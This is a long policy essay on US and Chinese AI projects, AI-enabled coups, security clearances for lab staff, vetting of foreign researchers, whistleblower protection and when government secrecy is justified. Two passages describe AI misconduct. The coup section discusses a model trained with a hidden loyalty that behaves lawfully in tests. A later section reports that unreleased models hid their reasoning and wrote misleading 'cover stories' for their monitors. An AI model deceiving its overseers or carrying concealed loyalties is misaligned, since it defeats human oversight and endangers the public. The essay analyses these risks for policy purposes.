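Harris and Harris also suggest that a Chinese investment of a trillion yuan in AI, which they value at about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices, could be a first move towards a national superintelligence effort. The money was a pledge by the state-owned Bank of China to finance AI businesses over five years. The pledge is good evidence of an ambitious industrial policy but only weak evidence of a secret project. Outsiders cannot rule one out. But if American planners classify their own work because they suspect a hidden Chinese project, Chinese planners will have the same reason to hide theirs.

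### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if all Western AGI development moved into a single project. Security is the most obvious benefit. One project has fewer systems to defend than five, and the government would probably give it the strongest protection available. But thieves would want its weights more, and might start attacking sooner. A larger project also has more points of weakness, such as employees and buildings. Instead of centralizing development, the government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

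The effect on racing is just as uncertain. A single project would end competition between American companies, which may now skimp on safety to keep up with each other. Pooling their chips might lengthen the American lead over China, and a country with a long lead can slow down when the AI becomes dangerous without falling behind. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and leaders who had promoted the project to voters as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause. Even without a race, fewer projects might be safer, since each developer adds another chance that an AI escapes control.

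Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has experts who can spot malpractice at the others, and each has a commercial reason to sell its best models, so many people can use them. A single project could imitate this, for example by letting many firms adapt its models and sell access to them. But its leaders could withdraw that permission, whereas a competing company that stopped selling good models would lose customers. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. It calls the note rough, and thinks nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

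Forethought makes this argument without relying much on classification. Classification would strengthen it, because experts inside the project could lose their clearances or go to prison for telling the public what they knew.

### Fewer people who can refuse

The worst outcome is a coup carried out with AI, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also from Forethought. People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do this work, the plotters need far fewer people.

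Davidson and his two colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone might train a secret loyalty into a model that behaves lawfully in tests, and the military might then adopt that model. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Secrecy helps most with the last two. A hidden loyalty is more likely to survive if few independent experts can examine the model, and people cannot prepare for an ability they do not know exists. The three therefore advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

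The argument depends on AI that can replace a great many soldiers and officials, and on a wide gap between the plotters' AI and everyone else's. Little in the public record suggests that AI can yet replace an army, but a small group with a good enough model could shut down banks or power stations by hacking, without any soldiers. Anthropic's tests of weaker models after the Fable 5 shutdown suggest that the gap between public models in finding software flaws was then fairly small. A secret project could pull much further ahead, and outsiders would have no way to measure how far.

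### The case against leaving it to companies

Supporters of a state project reply that all of this applies to companies too. Aschenbrenner thought it absurd to let a start-up's chief executive control superintelligence, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Ackerman makes a similar complaint about oligarchs. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed.

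Supporters of a state project are right that private ownership is no safeguard in itself, and Davidson and his colleagues also worry about coups by company executives. But a company cannot arrest its critics or classify its mistakes, courts and regulators can still punish it, and rivals compete for its customers. A state project would give one small group both the AI and the government's powers of coercion. The supporters' case becomes much stronger if a company grows too powerful for courts and regulators to restrain, which is the future Aschenbrenner has in mind.

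Public ownership also does not make a project accountable if officials classify most of what it does. Albert Engel had a vote on the army's budget and still could not find out what the Manhattan Project was making. Anyone who wants to nationalise AI companies because they are unaccountable should also want the resulting project to publish its rules and budget. Most of what supporters say about Chinese spies justifies guarding weights and research, not the rules and budget.

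### Models that never leave the lab

Companies may become more secretive without any state project. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models have been difficult and perhaps impossible to control in internal tests, and that some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Another idea is to sell products built with the strongest models without giving customers the models themselves.

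Part of Forethought's case for several projects is that competition would push companies to sell their best models. That argument would be weaker if companies stopped selling them, because each would have exclusive access to its own and the public would face several secret projects instead of one. Rivalry would still provide some protection, since no company could be sure it was ahead.

The US government might not know much about such models either. Under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, a company had to notify the government if it planned to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and had to share the results of its safety tests. Because the duty began with training, it would have covered models that were never released. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The voluntary review under the June 2026 order prepares models for release,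 so a developer that plans to keep its model in-house has little reason to request a review.

Some other channels remain. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, which might extend to internal models. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and exempts those summaries from public records requests. The Commerce Department could also apply export controls to an internal model, since its June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but officials would first have to learn that the model existed.

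In 2025 a former lab researcher told Harris and Harris that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs" and that companies were discouraging technical staff from talking to officials. Harris and Harris added that Chinese spies might at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government did. Both claims rest largely on anonymous interviews, and the labs and the government have grown closer since. But officials who depend on a company's briefings are in much the same position as the senators who depended on briefings from the CIA.

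The public has mostly learned about unreleased models from leaks, accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, and achievements that the companies chose to announce. One such achievement was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had stood open for more than 150 years. A mathematician at Anthropic presented it with the help of a research model that the company had not released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. A reporting duty could also begin during training, as it did under Biden's order, so that officials would know a model existed without owning it or waiting for its release.

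## What changes when AI lab staff need security clearances?

Officials who learn that a lab has a powerful internal model may also want a say in which employees work on it. In December 2026 the NSA was considering whether to require people in the AI industry to hold a government security clearance before doing sensitive work on breaking encryption, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency also wanted to see any significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at its request.

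The NSA had a serious reason for the rule. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had told the agency they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics of code-breaking, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. But clearances normally apply to company staff who handle secrets for the government, and Reuters noted that officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not establish whether the rule would be binding or who would enforce it. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a much gentler arrangement, in which cryptographers would voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication.

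### How a person gets a clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance alone. The process usually runs as follows:

1. A government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the candidate, because the job requires classified information.
2. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Lying on it is a crime.
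3. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers against records. For a Top Secret clearance they normally also interview the candidate, colleagues and neighbours.
4. An adjudicator weighs the results against 13 guidelines, on matters such as foreign influence, money and alcohol.
5. A successful candidate signs a nondisclosure agreement and enters continuous vetting, in which automated systems keep checking criminal, financial and other records. This is replacing the old practice of reinvestigating people every five or ten years.

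Adjudicators must resolve any doubt against the candidate, which is the reverse of the rule for classifying documents.

*Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, names the director as the government's Security Executive Agent, the official responsible for clearance standards. Jay Clayton is now the director and also leads Trump's task force on super intelligence, so he has a leading role in both AI policy and setting the rules on who may see the secrets behind it.

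The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) consulted practitioners for its report *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) and found that a Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence material under extra controls, takes at least six months and often a year or more. The agency pays more than $5,000 for a first Top Secret clearance. Some agencies grant interim clearances after a quick review of the paperwork, which can save months, but others restrict people with interim clearances so much that the clearances are of little use.

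Agencies also apply the clearance guidelines differently. LawAI's experts said that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others may disregard use from several years ago. This matters in Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common and an engineer may have bought marijuana legally under state law. Even an employee with an active clearance may wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it.

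The company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before its staff can do classified work as contractors. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The company signs a security agreement, its senior managers get clearances, and it appoints people to run security and watch for insider threats. Officials also examine foreign ownership. A small foreign stake may require only a promise from the board, but foreign control can mean that government-approved US citizens must run the cleared business. OpenAI's investors include Japan's SoftBank, and Anthropic has taken money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, so this is a practical question for both. A lab can avoid some of this work by supplying its model through a cleared partner, as Anthropic did with Palantir in 2024.

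### Vetting short of a clearance

In NSPM-11, the White House offered a lighter alternative to security clearances. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies until early October 2026 to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships might include help with vetting staff. Passing such a check would not give an employee access to government secrets or impose a lifelong duty of secrecy.

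State law gives AI companies a reason to accept government help with vetting. A California employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company cannot sensibly give a suspected spy its assessment. Agencies could instead keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation on access. The company would avoid the disclosure problem, but an employee could lose a job because of a file that neither the employee nor the company has seen. People who lose a security clearance, by contrast, usually get at least a written explanation and a chance to reply.

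*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for the labs themselves. Security Level 5 is meant to protect AI systems against the highest-priority operations of the most capable attackers, such as large states. The standard sets five tiers of vetting, along with monitoring of staff and restrictions that continue after they leave. It also notes that companies may need the government's help.

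AI labs have little reason to pay for this security on their own. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a lab bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state compromises its systems. It also falls behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't. Nevo therefore proposes a national effort that would cover personnel as well as computers.

LawAI studied a different need, getting outside experts into government during an AI emergency. Most of these experts work for companies, universities and nonprofits. Even the faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months. One of them lets an agency borrow staff and share the cost of their salaries, but it excludes for-profit companies. Conflict-of-interest rules could also require an engineer to sell shares in order to do a few weeks' work.

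LawAI's main proposal is a reserve corps of experts who get clearances in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until the government calls them up. NSPM-11 directed officials to begin setting up something similar, an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government. Clearing a few hundred reservists would be much less disruptive than clearing whole laboratories, and the wait for clearances would come before a crisis instead of during one.

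### Foreign researchers

Only US citizens can get a security clearance. The government can give a foreigner limited access in unusual cases, but a lab could not rely on these exceptions to staff itself. According to figures collected by Just Security, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Among researchers who published at the leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures overstate how many people a citizens-only rule would exclude, since some have become US citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. The labs do not publish their own numbers.

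Companies with foreign staff are already subject to the "deemed export" rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer, the law treats this as an export to France, and the company may need a licence. The rule does not apply to green card holders. Chip makers and aircraft companies have worked under it for decades.

Export law is hard to apply to AI because a model can produce controlled information on request. A French engineer who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive an answer that the law restricts, even if the model itself is unrestricted. Just Security recommends that labs write technology control plans, which set out who may use what and under which conditions. Other industries log who opened a file, but a lab would have to log employees' questions to the model and its answers.

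According to a report in The Information cited by Just Security, the administration considered going further and barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but left the idea out of the June order because the industry objected. Ten days after the order, a Commerce Department directive to Anthropic effectively barred the company's foreign employees from frontier models for more than two weeks.

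In the Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic, under secretary Emil Michael wrote in a court declaration of 17 March that the company employed "a large number of foreign nationals", many of them from China (quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, 2026). He argued that these employees might comply with China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to help with the state's intelligence work.

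Michael's argument is partly sound, because even an honest employee may have parents in China whom officials there can threaten. But he added that other labs with foreign staff posed less risk because their leaders had given assurances and behaved in a "responsible and trustworthy" way. On this reasoning, the same Chinese engineer would pose a greater risk at a company on worse terms with the Pentagon. At a hearing in May, the appeals judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

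The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October gave supporters of tighter rules a concrete example. Prosecutors charged him with secretly installing a recorder in a conference room to capture talk about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The Washington Post article *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) described him as a Saudi national who had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card. The deemed export rule would therefore not have applied to him. A clearance requirement would have kept him out, along with every other green card holder, but it does not stop citizens from spying. Aldrich Ames, an American CIA officer with a Top Secret clearance, spied for Moscow for nine years.

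Just Security argues for vetting people according to the harm they could do. Most staff would need only a basic check. Those who use unreleased models, or run tests on weapons or hacking, would answer questions about travel, money and continuing ties to certain countries. The few who can move model weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. Just Security also argues that excluding all foreigners would send talented researchers to competitors, especially China, which actively recruits them.

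Even this plan is hard on Chinese nationals. Export law has an exception that covers some technology for citizens of partner countries, but it has none like it for Chinese nationals, so each would need an individual licence for controlled work. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse permission. In practice, a lab would have to keep Chinese nationals away from some weapons tests, whatever their conduct. The plan is still much better than a ban, because it puts the strictest limits on the few jobs where a spy could steal the most.

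### Silence after the job ends

The standard nondisclosure agreement for a clearance binds the signer for life, even after the clearance ends, and lets the government claim money earned from a disclosure. Access to sensitive compartmented information requires a second agreement, under which the signer must submit writing on related subjects to the government before showing it to anyone without clearance, including a publisher.

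The Supreme Court enforced such a promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim the book contained classified information, but the Court let the government take his profits because he had skipped the review. Five former officials later challenged the review system as a violation of free speech, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2021.

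AI labs already make researchers clear papers with managers and lawyers, so government review would not be the first limit on what they can publish. But the consequences of breaking the rules would be much worse. A company can normally sue an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, and prosecutors can bring charges if the employee steals trade secrets. Someone who deliberately discloses national defence information risks up to ten years in prison on each count under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. A separate statute with the same maximum sentence covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, the field in which the NSA now wants clearances.

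Cleared researchers also have trouble separating what they learned from classified material from what they learned elsewhere. Someone who has read a classified assessment of a Chinese model and later writes about Chinese AI must work out which opinions came from the assessment. Many would find it safer to write nothing. LawAI's reserve corps would have some of the same problem, because its members would be the independent experts journalists and legislators usually ask.

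### When officials withdraw a clearance

Courts give people little protection if the government refuses or withdraws a clearance. The leading case concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a navy submarine facility in Washington state. In 1983 the navy denied him a clearance, citing criminal convictions and a history of drinking, and then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints.

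In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board could not examine whether the navy was right to deny the clearance. The board could check only whether the navy had denied it, whether the job required it, and whether a transfer to other work had been feasible. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one depends on predicting how someone will behave, which outsiders are badly placed to second-guess.

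The decision left Congress free to provide for review, and many judges will still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution. Employees of private companies also have an older protection. In 1959, the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his clearance, and therefore his job, because of statements by witnesses he never faced. President Eisenhower then created hearings for contractors' employees. These hearings take place within the executive branch, and an agency head can deny them on security grounds.

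A president can use clearances against a whole company. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. Trump also told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security firm where Krebs then worked, and Krebs resigned a week later. A lab with hundreds of cleared employees would have far more to lose. But companies have some legal protection when the text of an order makes its motive plain. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie that included the suspension of clearances there.

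### The Oppenheimer hearing

Officials seldom put in writing that a person's policy advice is a reason for challenging his clearance, but they did in the case of J. Robert Oppenheimer. He had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war and then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. In October 1949 the committee advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman ordered work on it anyway. Four years later William Borden, who had run the staff of Congress's joint committee on atomic energy, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, gave him the choice of resigning or answering charges, one of which was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and slowed work on it.

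A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case behind closed doors in April and May 1954. The government's lawyer used classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyer, who had no clearance, could not read. The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed on what it learned. There was real evidence against him. He had had many Communist friends, and he admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision four to one on 29 June, citing his character and associations.

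When the Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, his consulting contract was due to expire the next day. The physicist Isidor Rabi had told the hearing board that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Revoking the clearance did little more to protect secrets than letting the contract expire would have, but it ended Oppenheimer's influence and showed other scientists what might happen to them if they opposed official policy. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

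Oppenheimer's case is hard to judge because he admitted lying, and the same difficulty could arise at an AI lab. A cleared safety researcher who told officials to halt a training run might also have failed to report a foreign friend or past drug use. If the researcher then lost the clearance, the officials could cite a real violation, and under *Egan* a court would not normally ask whether they would have overlooked it in someone who had not opposed the training run.

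### Warning the public

Lab employees have had trouble speaking out even without clearances. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a right to warn the public. They complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were still legal.

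A bill to close this gap has stalled. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect employees who report AI dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Employees who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter, an unofficial tracker, recorded no further action by June 2026. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one AI law enacted by this Congress, which covers intimate images published without consent. The bill had support from 22 advocacy groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for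 AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

California's 2025 frontier AI law protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who came across the same danger might not qualify.

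If AI lab staff needed clearances, these laws would no longer cover many of their warnings. An employee of an intelligence agency or its contractor who finds serious wrongdoing in a classified programme can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The complaint can then go to the congressional intelligence committees. No law protects an employee who gives classified evidence to a newspaper. The 13 signatories of the 2024 letter could address the public, but cleared colleagues worried about a classified test would have to tell only the officials and legislators entitled to hear the concern, and could not disclose the answer.

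Grassley's bill would not fix this, because it restrains employers, and it is the government that revokes clearances. If the government revokes an engineer's clearance, the lab can dismiss the engineer and say it had no choice. Federal law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure, but it sends complaints to inspectors general and agency panels and rules out court review.

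### What cleared staff could do

Clearances would let intelligence agencies tell lab staff things about foreign spying that they cannot share with uncleared people. Companies are trying to make up for that missing information themselves. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). At OpenAI, some staff raised security concerns even before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to former employees and others cited in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). Managers would find it harder to put off a specific warning from an intelligence agency than a colleague's general worry.

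Cleared engineers could also check officials' claims. In June Anthropic complained that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a jailbreak. If officials held classified evidence of something worse, a cleared engineer could have read it and either found a mistake in it or persuaded the company to act. Such disputes may be more common than they appear. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or held back several unreleased models under an NSA review that goes further than the public knows. Officials would benefit too, because a researcher who can discuss classified results directly is a better source than a policy team that filters the information.

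Most of these benefits require only a few cleared people. A lab could choose them from its research and safety staff as well as its executives, so that the group includes someone who understands the test. Some companies can already get clearances without a defence contract, because a 2010 executive order set up a programme for sharing classified information with state and local governments and private firms. But a cleared security chief who learns which team a foreign service has targeted may not be allowed to tell that team. As they do for companies facing cyberattacks, agencies can ease this problem by writing an unclassified version of the warning, which foreign engineers could also read.

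## When is secrecy about advanced AI justified, and what does it cost?

An intelligence agency that warns a lab about a spy has a good reason to hide how it found out. Other secrets about AI need their own arguments, because a reason for hiding model weights may not justify hiding a rule or a list of companies.

### What a thief could take

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, but in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) he argues that the government should treat the most capable AI models as state secrets. He was responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had proposed a law requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but thinks it cannot protect a lab from espionage, because a company that publishes a thorough and honest safety report could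 still lose its model weights to a Chinese spy.

Arnold would regulate models in three tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test them and be open about the results, while the state enforced secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. High-risk models would require staff with security clearances and government-audited data centres, and a new classification system would cover both the models and the methods for building them. Independent computer scientists would sit on the task force that drew the lines between tiers, and the plan does not require the government to keep the rules secret.

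The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that stealing them would be like the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. A thief could also remove the safeguards a company had put around its model. Customers can use a model without having its weights, so the public loses fairly little when they are kept secret, though outside scientists who study how models work do lose something.

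The case for keeping training methods secret is less clear. Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing them could be worth as much to China as having ten or more times the computing power. He thought labs could protect them, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to carry out a particular breakthrough. But rivals can rediscover a method, and secrecy keeps researchers elsewhere from checking or improving it.

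Classification may also be unnecessary for protecting methods. Aschenbrenner himself pointed to trading firms that guard secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He believed that private companies could protect such secrets from ordinary economic espionage, but not from a state that made stealing them its top priority. That is a good argument for government help with security, but it does not settle whether researchers should face prison for discussing an idea.

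### Tests, flaws and negotiations

Officials have two reasons to hide the questions in a benchmark. A detailed hacking test, with answers, could teach someone to hack. Publishing the questions can also make the test unreliable, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability being tested, and a developer who wants to avoid a review could train a model to answer them wrong. AI researchers often deal with this without classifying anything, by describing a test, publishing sample questions and holding back the rest.

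Software flaws need secrecy for a shorter time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Secrecy protects users while the company works on the repair, and the deadline keeps the company from putting it off forever. A government clearinghouse could set and publish similar deadlines.

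Negotiators also need some privacy. In private, an engineer may tell officials about a weakness that the company would never admit in front of its competitors, and diplomats can try out concessions. Kogelmann (2021), in *Secret Government*, argues that even legislators deliberate better behind closed doors, but only if they are chosen in a particular way and outsiders can hold them accountable.

Without such conditions, the exception tends to cover more and more cases. The British government used a veto reserved for exceptional cases to block the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, arguing that ministers must be able to challenge each other in private. The Information Commissioner replied that the most important meetings would always seem exceptional, so the public might always have to wait at least 30 years to see their minutes.

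### Thompson's test

Voters cannot judge a policy they know nothing about, yet some policies they would support fail if officials announce them. In his 1999 article "Democratic Secrecy", the political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed resolving this conflict by letting officials keep a policy secret if the secrecy is necessary and the decision to allow the secrecy is public. He called this "second order publicity about first order secrecy".

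The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) uses a police raid on the mafia to show how secrecy could be justified. If police announced the date, the gangsters would hide, but that does not make the raid unjust. Citizens can still debate a general rule that allows surprise raids. The same reasoning can even cover an agency's refusal to confirm that a record exists, provided that the public has debated the permitted grounds for refusal and somebody checks how officials use them.

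Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, gives Thompson's idea a firmer basis. People accept that a law can bind them even if they think it mistaken, so its authority does not depend on their approval. Citizens can likewise authorise officials to act within agreed limits without knowing every decision they make. But Mokrosinska adds that a rule has no authority over the people meant to follow it if they cannot find out what it requires. Her defence of secrecy also covers only secrets the public knows exist.

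The difficulty with Thompson's test is deciding how specific the public rule must be. Executive Order 13526, which is public, lets officials classify the capabilities of systems relating to national security. If a rule that broad is enough, almost any classified fact about a frontier model passes. The test is stricter if it requires a public rule specifically about AI testing, with stated reasons that people can dispute.

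Officials often justify secrecy by necessity alone. Mokrosinska rejects this in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). If a serious enough threat can override accountability, officials can argue for a lower threshold with each new threat, until little accountability is left. She accepts that people may later be glad that someone took an emergency measure, but does not think this gives officials authority to repeat it. An emergency restriction on an AI model could earn that approval only if the public eventually learned enough to judge it.

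### Sagar's problem

Thompson's test depends on someone checking that officials follow the public rule. Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, argues that legislators and judges are poorly equipped to do this because they lack the relevant information and cannot tell how much harm disclosure would cause.

A 1980 case described in the Claremont Review of Books shows how far judges may defer to an intelligence agency. The CIA refused to release the names and fees of private lawyers it had hired, arguing that an enemy analyst could work out the size of a secret operation from the size of the legal bill. The judge accepted this argument, saying that a court without expertise must give substantial weight to what the agency told it.

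Giving a few legislators access to everything would not solve the problem. They would have to work in secret too, so the public would have no more reason to trust them than to trust the officials they oversaw. In *Secrets and Leaks*, a review for the CIA's journal, Manosevitz relays Sagar's point that briefed legislators cannot lawfully disclose a programme or investigate it in public unless something else brings it to light.

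Sagar reluctantly concludes that only leaks can reliably expose abuse. He would excuse a leaker who has clear evidence of an abuse of power, discloses no more than necessary, does not endanger the public disproportionately and acts openly. In cases of gross wrongdoing, he also accepts anonymous leaks. Leaking the government's AI review framework would be hard to justify by this standard. The leaker would have good evidence, but refusing to publish a policy is not clearly an abuse of power.

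Steven Aftergood, who directed a long-running project on government secrecy, thinks Sagar gives up too early on official review. In *Secrets and Leaks* (Aftergood, 2014), his review of Sagar's book, he cites a panel of executive officials that hears appeals against classification. Between 1996 and 2012, the panel fully overturned the agency's decision in 27% of its cases and partly overturned it in another 41%. Officials who did not classify a document themselves can therefore be quite willing to release it, at least when an outsider has asked for that particular document.

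### From weights to lists of names

Keeping model weights secret easily passes Thompson's test. Congress could openly debate a law requiring developers to guard them, because people can judge such a law without seeing the weights. Sagar's problem is also mild here, because an overseer can inspect the security and question the model without a copy of the weights. Training methods are harder to oversee. Someone checking whether training taught a model to hide its intentions may need to see how the company trained it, and would need unusual expertise to understand what they saw.

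The June 2026 order partly meets Thompson's condition for benchmarks. Anyone can read that the government tests for hacking ability and that the process is classified. But the order gives no specific reason for the classification, and Congress has not approved it. Sagar's problem is severe here because judges and most members of Congress could not tell a good hacking test from a bad one, and the NSA also decides which models pass the threshold.

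The best precedent for a hidden threshold is probably in tax law. The US tax authority publishes the rules that decide how much people owe, but Congress lets it keep secret its standards for choosing which returns to audit. If taxpayers knew those standards, cheats could stay just inside them. A threshold that only selects models for review resembles an audit standard. But Congress approved the secrecy of audit standards in a public statute, and a taxpayer who loses an audit can appeal. The case for hiding an AI threshold would be much stronger with the same two protections. Officials could also describe the hacking abilities that concern them in plain language and withhold only the threshold score.

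The case for secrecy is weakest for the review rules. They are meant to guide companies, so under Mokrosinska's condition they have little authority over a developer who has not read them. Sagar's problem hardly arises, because people can judge whether a deadline is reasonable or an appeal is fair without secret knowledge. If a few lines would help an attacker, officials could remove them and publish the rest. Officials have long tended to withhold everything instead. In *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of its 1997 report, a commission created by Congress complained that staff at some agencies still stamped documents "Entire Text Classified" although the rules told them to mark each part separately.

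Officials need to separate the names of developers who have joined the review from the names of trusted partners who get a model early. The developers' names would help a spy little, because the companies that build frontier models are well known. The partners' names are more sensitive, since a thief might find it easier to break into a partner than into the lab. Officials could publish the criteria for selecting partners now and the partners' names once the model is on general sale. Until then, a committee could check the names against the criteria, which takes less technical skill than judging a benchmark.

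### How much is classified without need?

Any argument for a narrow secret must account for how officials use classification in practice. In its 1997 report, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, called secrecy a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. It found that officials too often used classification to keep people from understanding how they made policy. Goitein (2023) told the Senate in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* that official inquiries had reached similar conclusions since 1956, and that governments had almost never adopted their recommendations.

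People have put numbers on the problem in very different ways:

| Who judged | What they found | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board task force, 1970 | Classified scientific and technical information could shrink by perhaps 90% | Expert opinion |
| Rodney McDaniel, a Reagan national security official | Only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets | Personal estimate |
| Carol Haave, a Pentagon intelligence official, 2004 | Half | Answer under questioning |
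| William Leonard, head of the classification oversight office, 2004 | More than half | Professional judgment |
| Thomas Kean, chair of the 9/11 Commission | 75% | Personal estimate |
| National Archives, 2006 | 24% of decisions to reclassify public records were clearly wrong | Audit |

Haave's figure is the best known and one of the weakest. *Half of All Secrets Are Improperly Classified, Official Says* (Secrecy News, 2004) reports that when a congressman pressed her for a percentage at a hearing, she replied, "How about if I say 50-50?" *How Much Overclassification?* (Blanton, 2005) collected several of the other estimates for Congress. Most come from experienced people who had read a lot of classified material but had not drawn a random sample of it.

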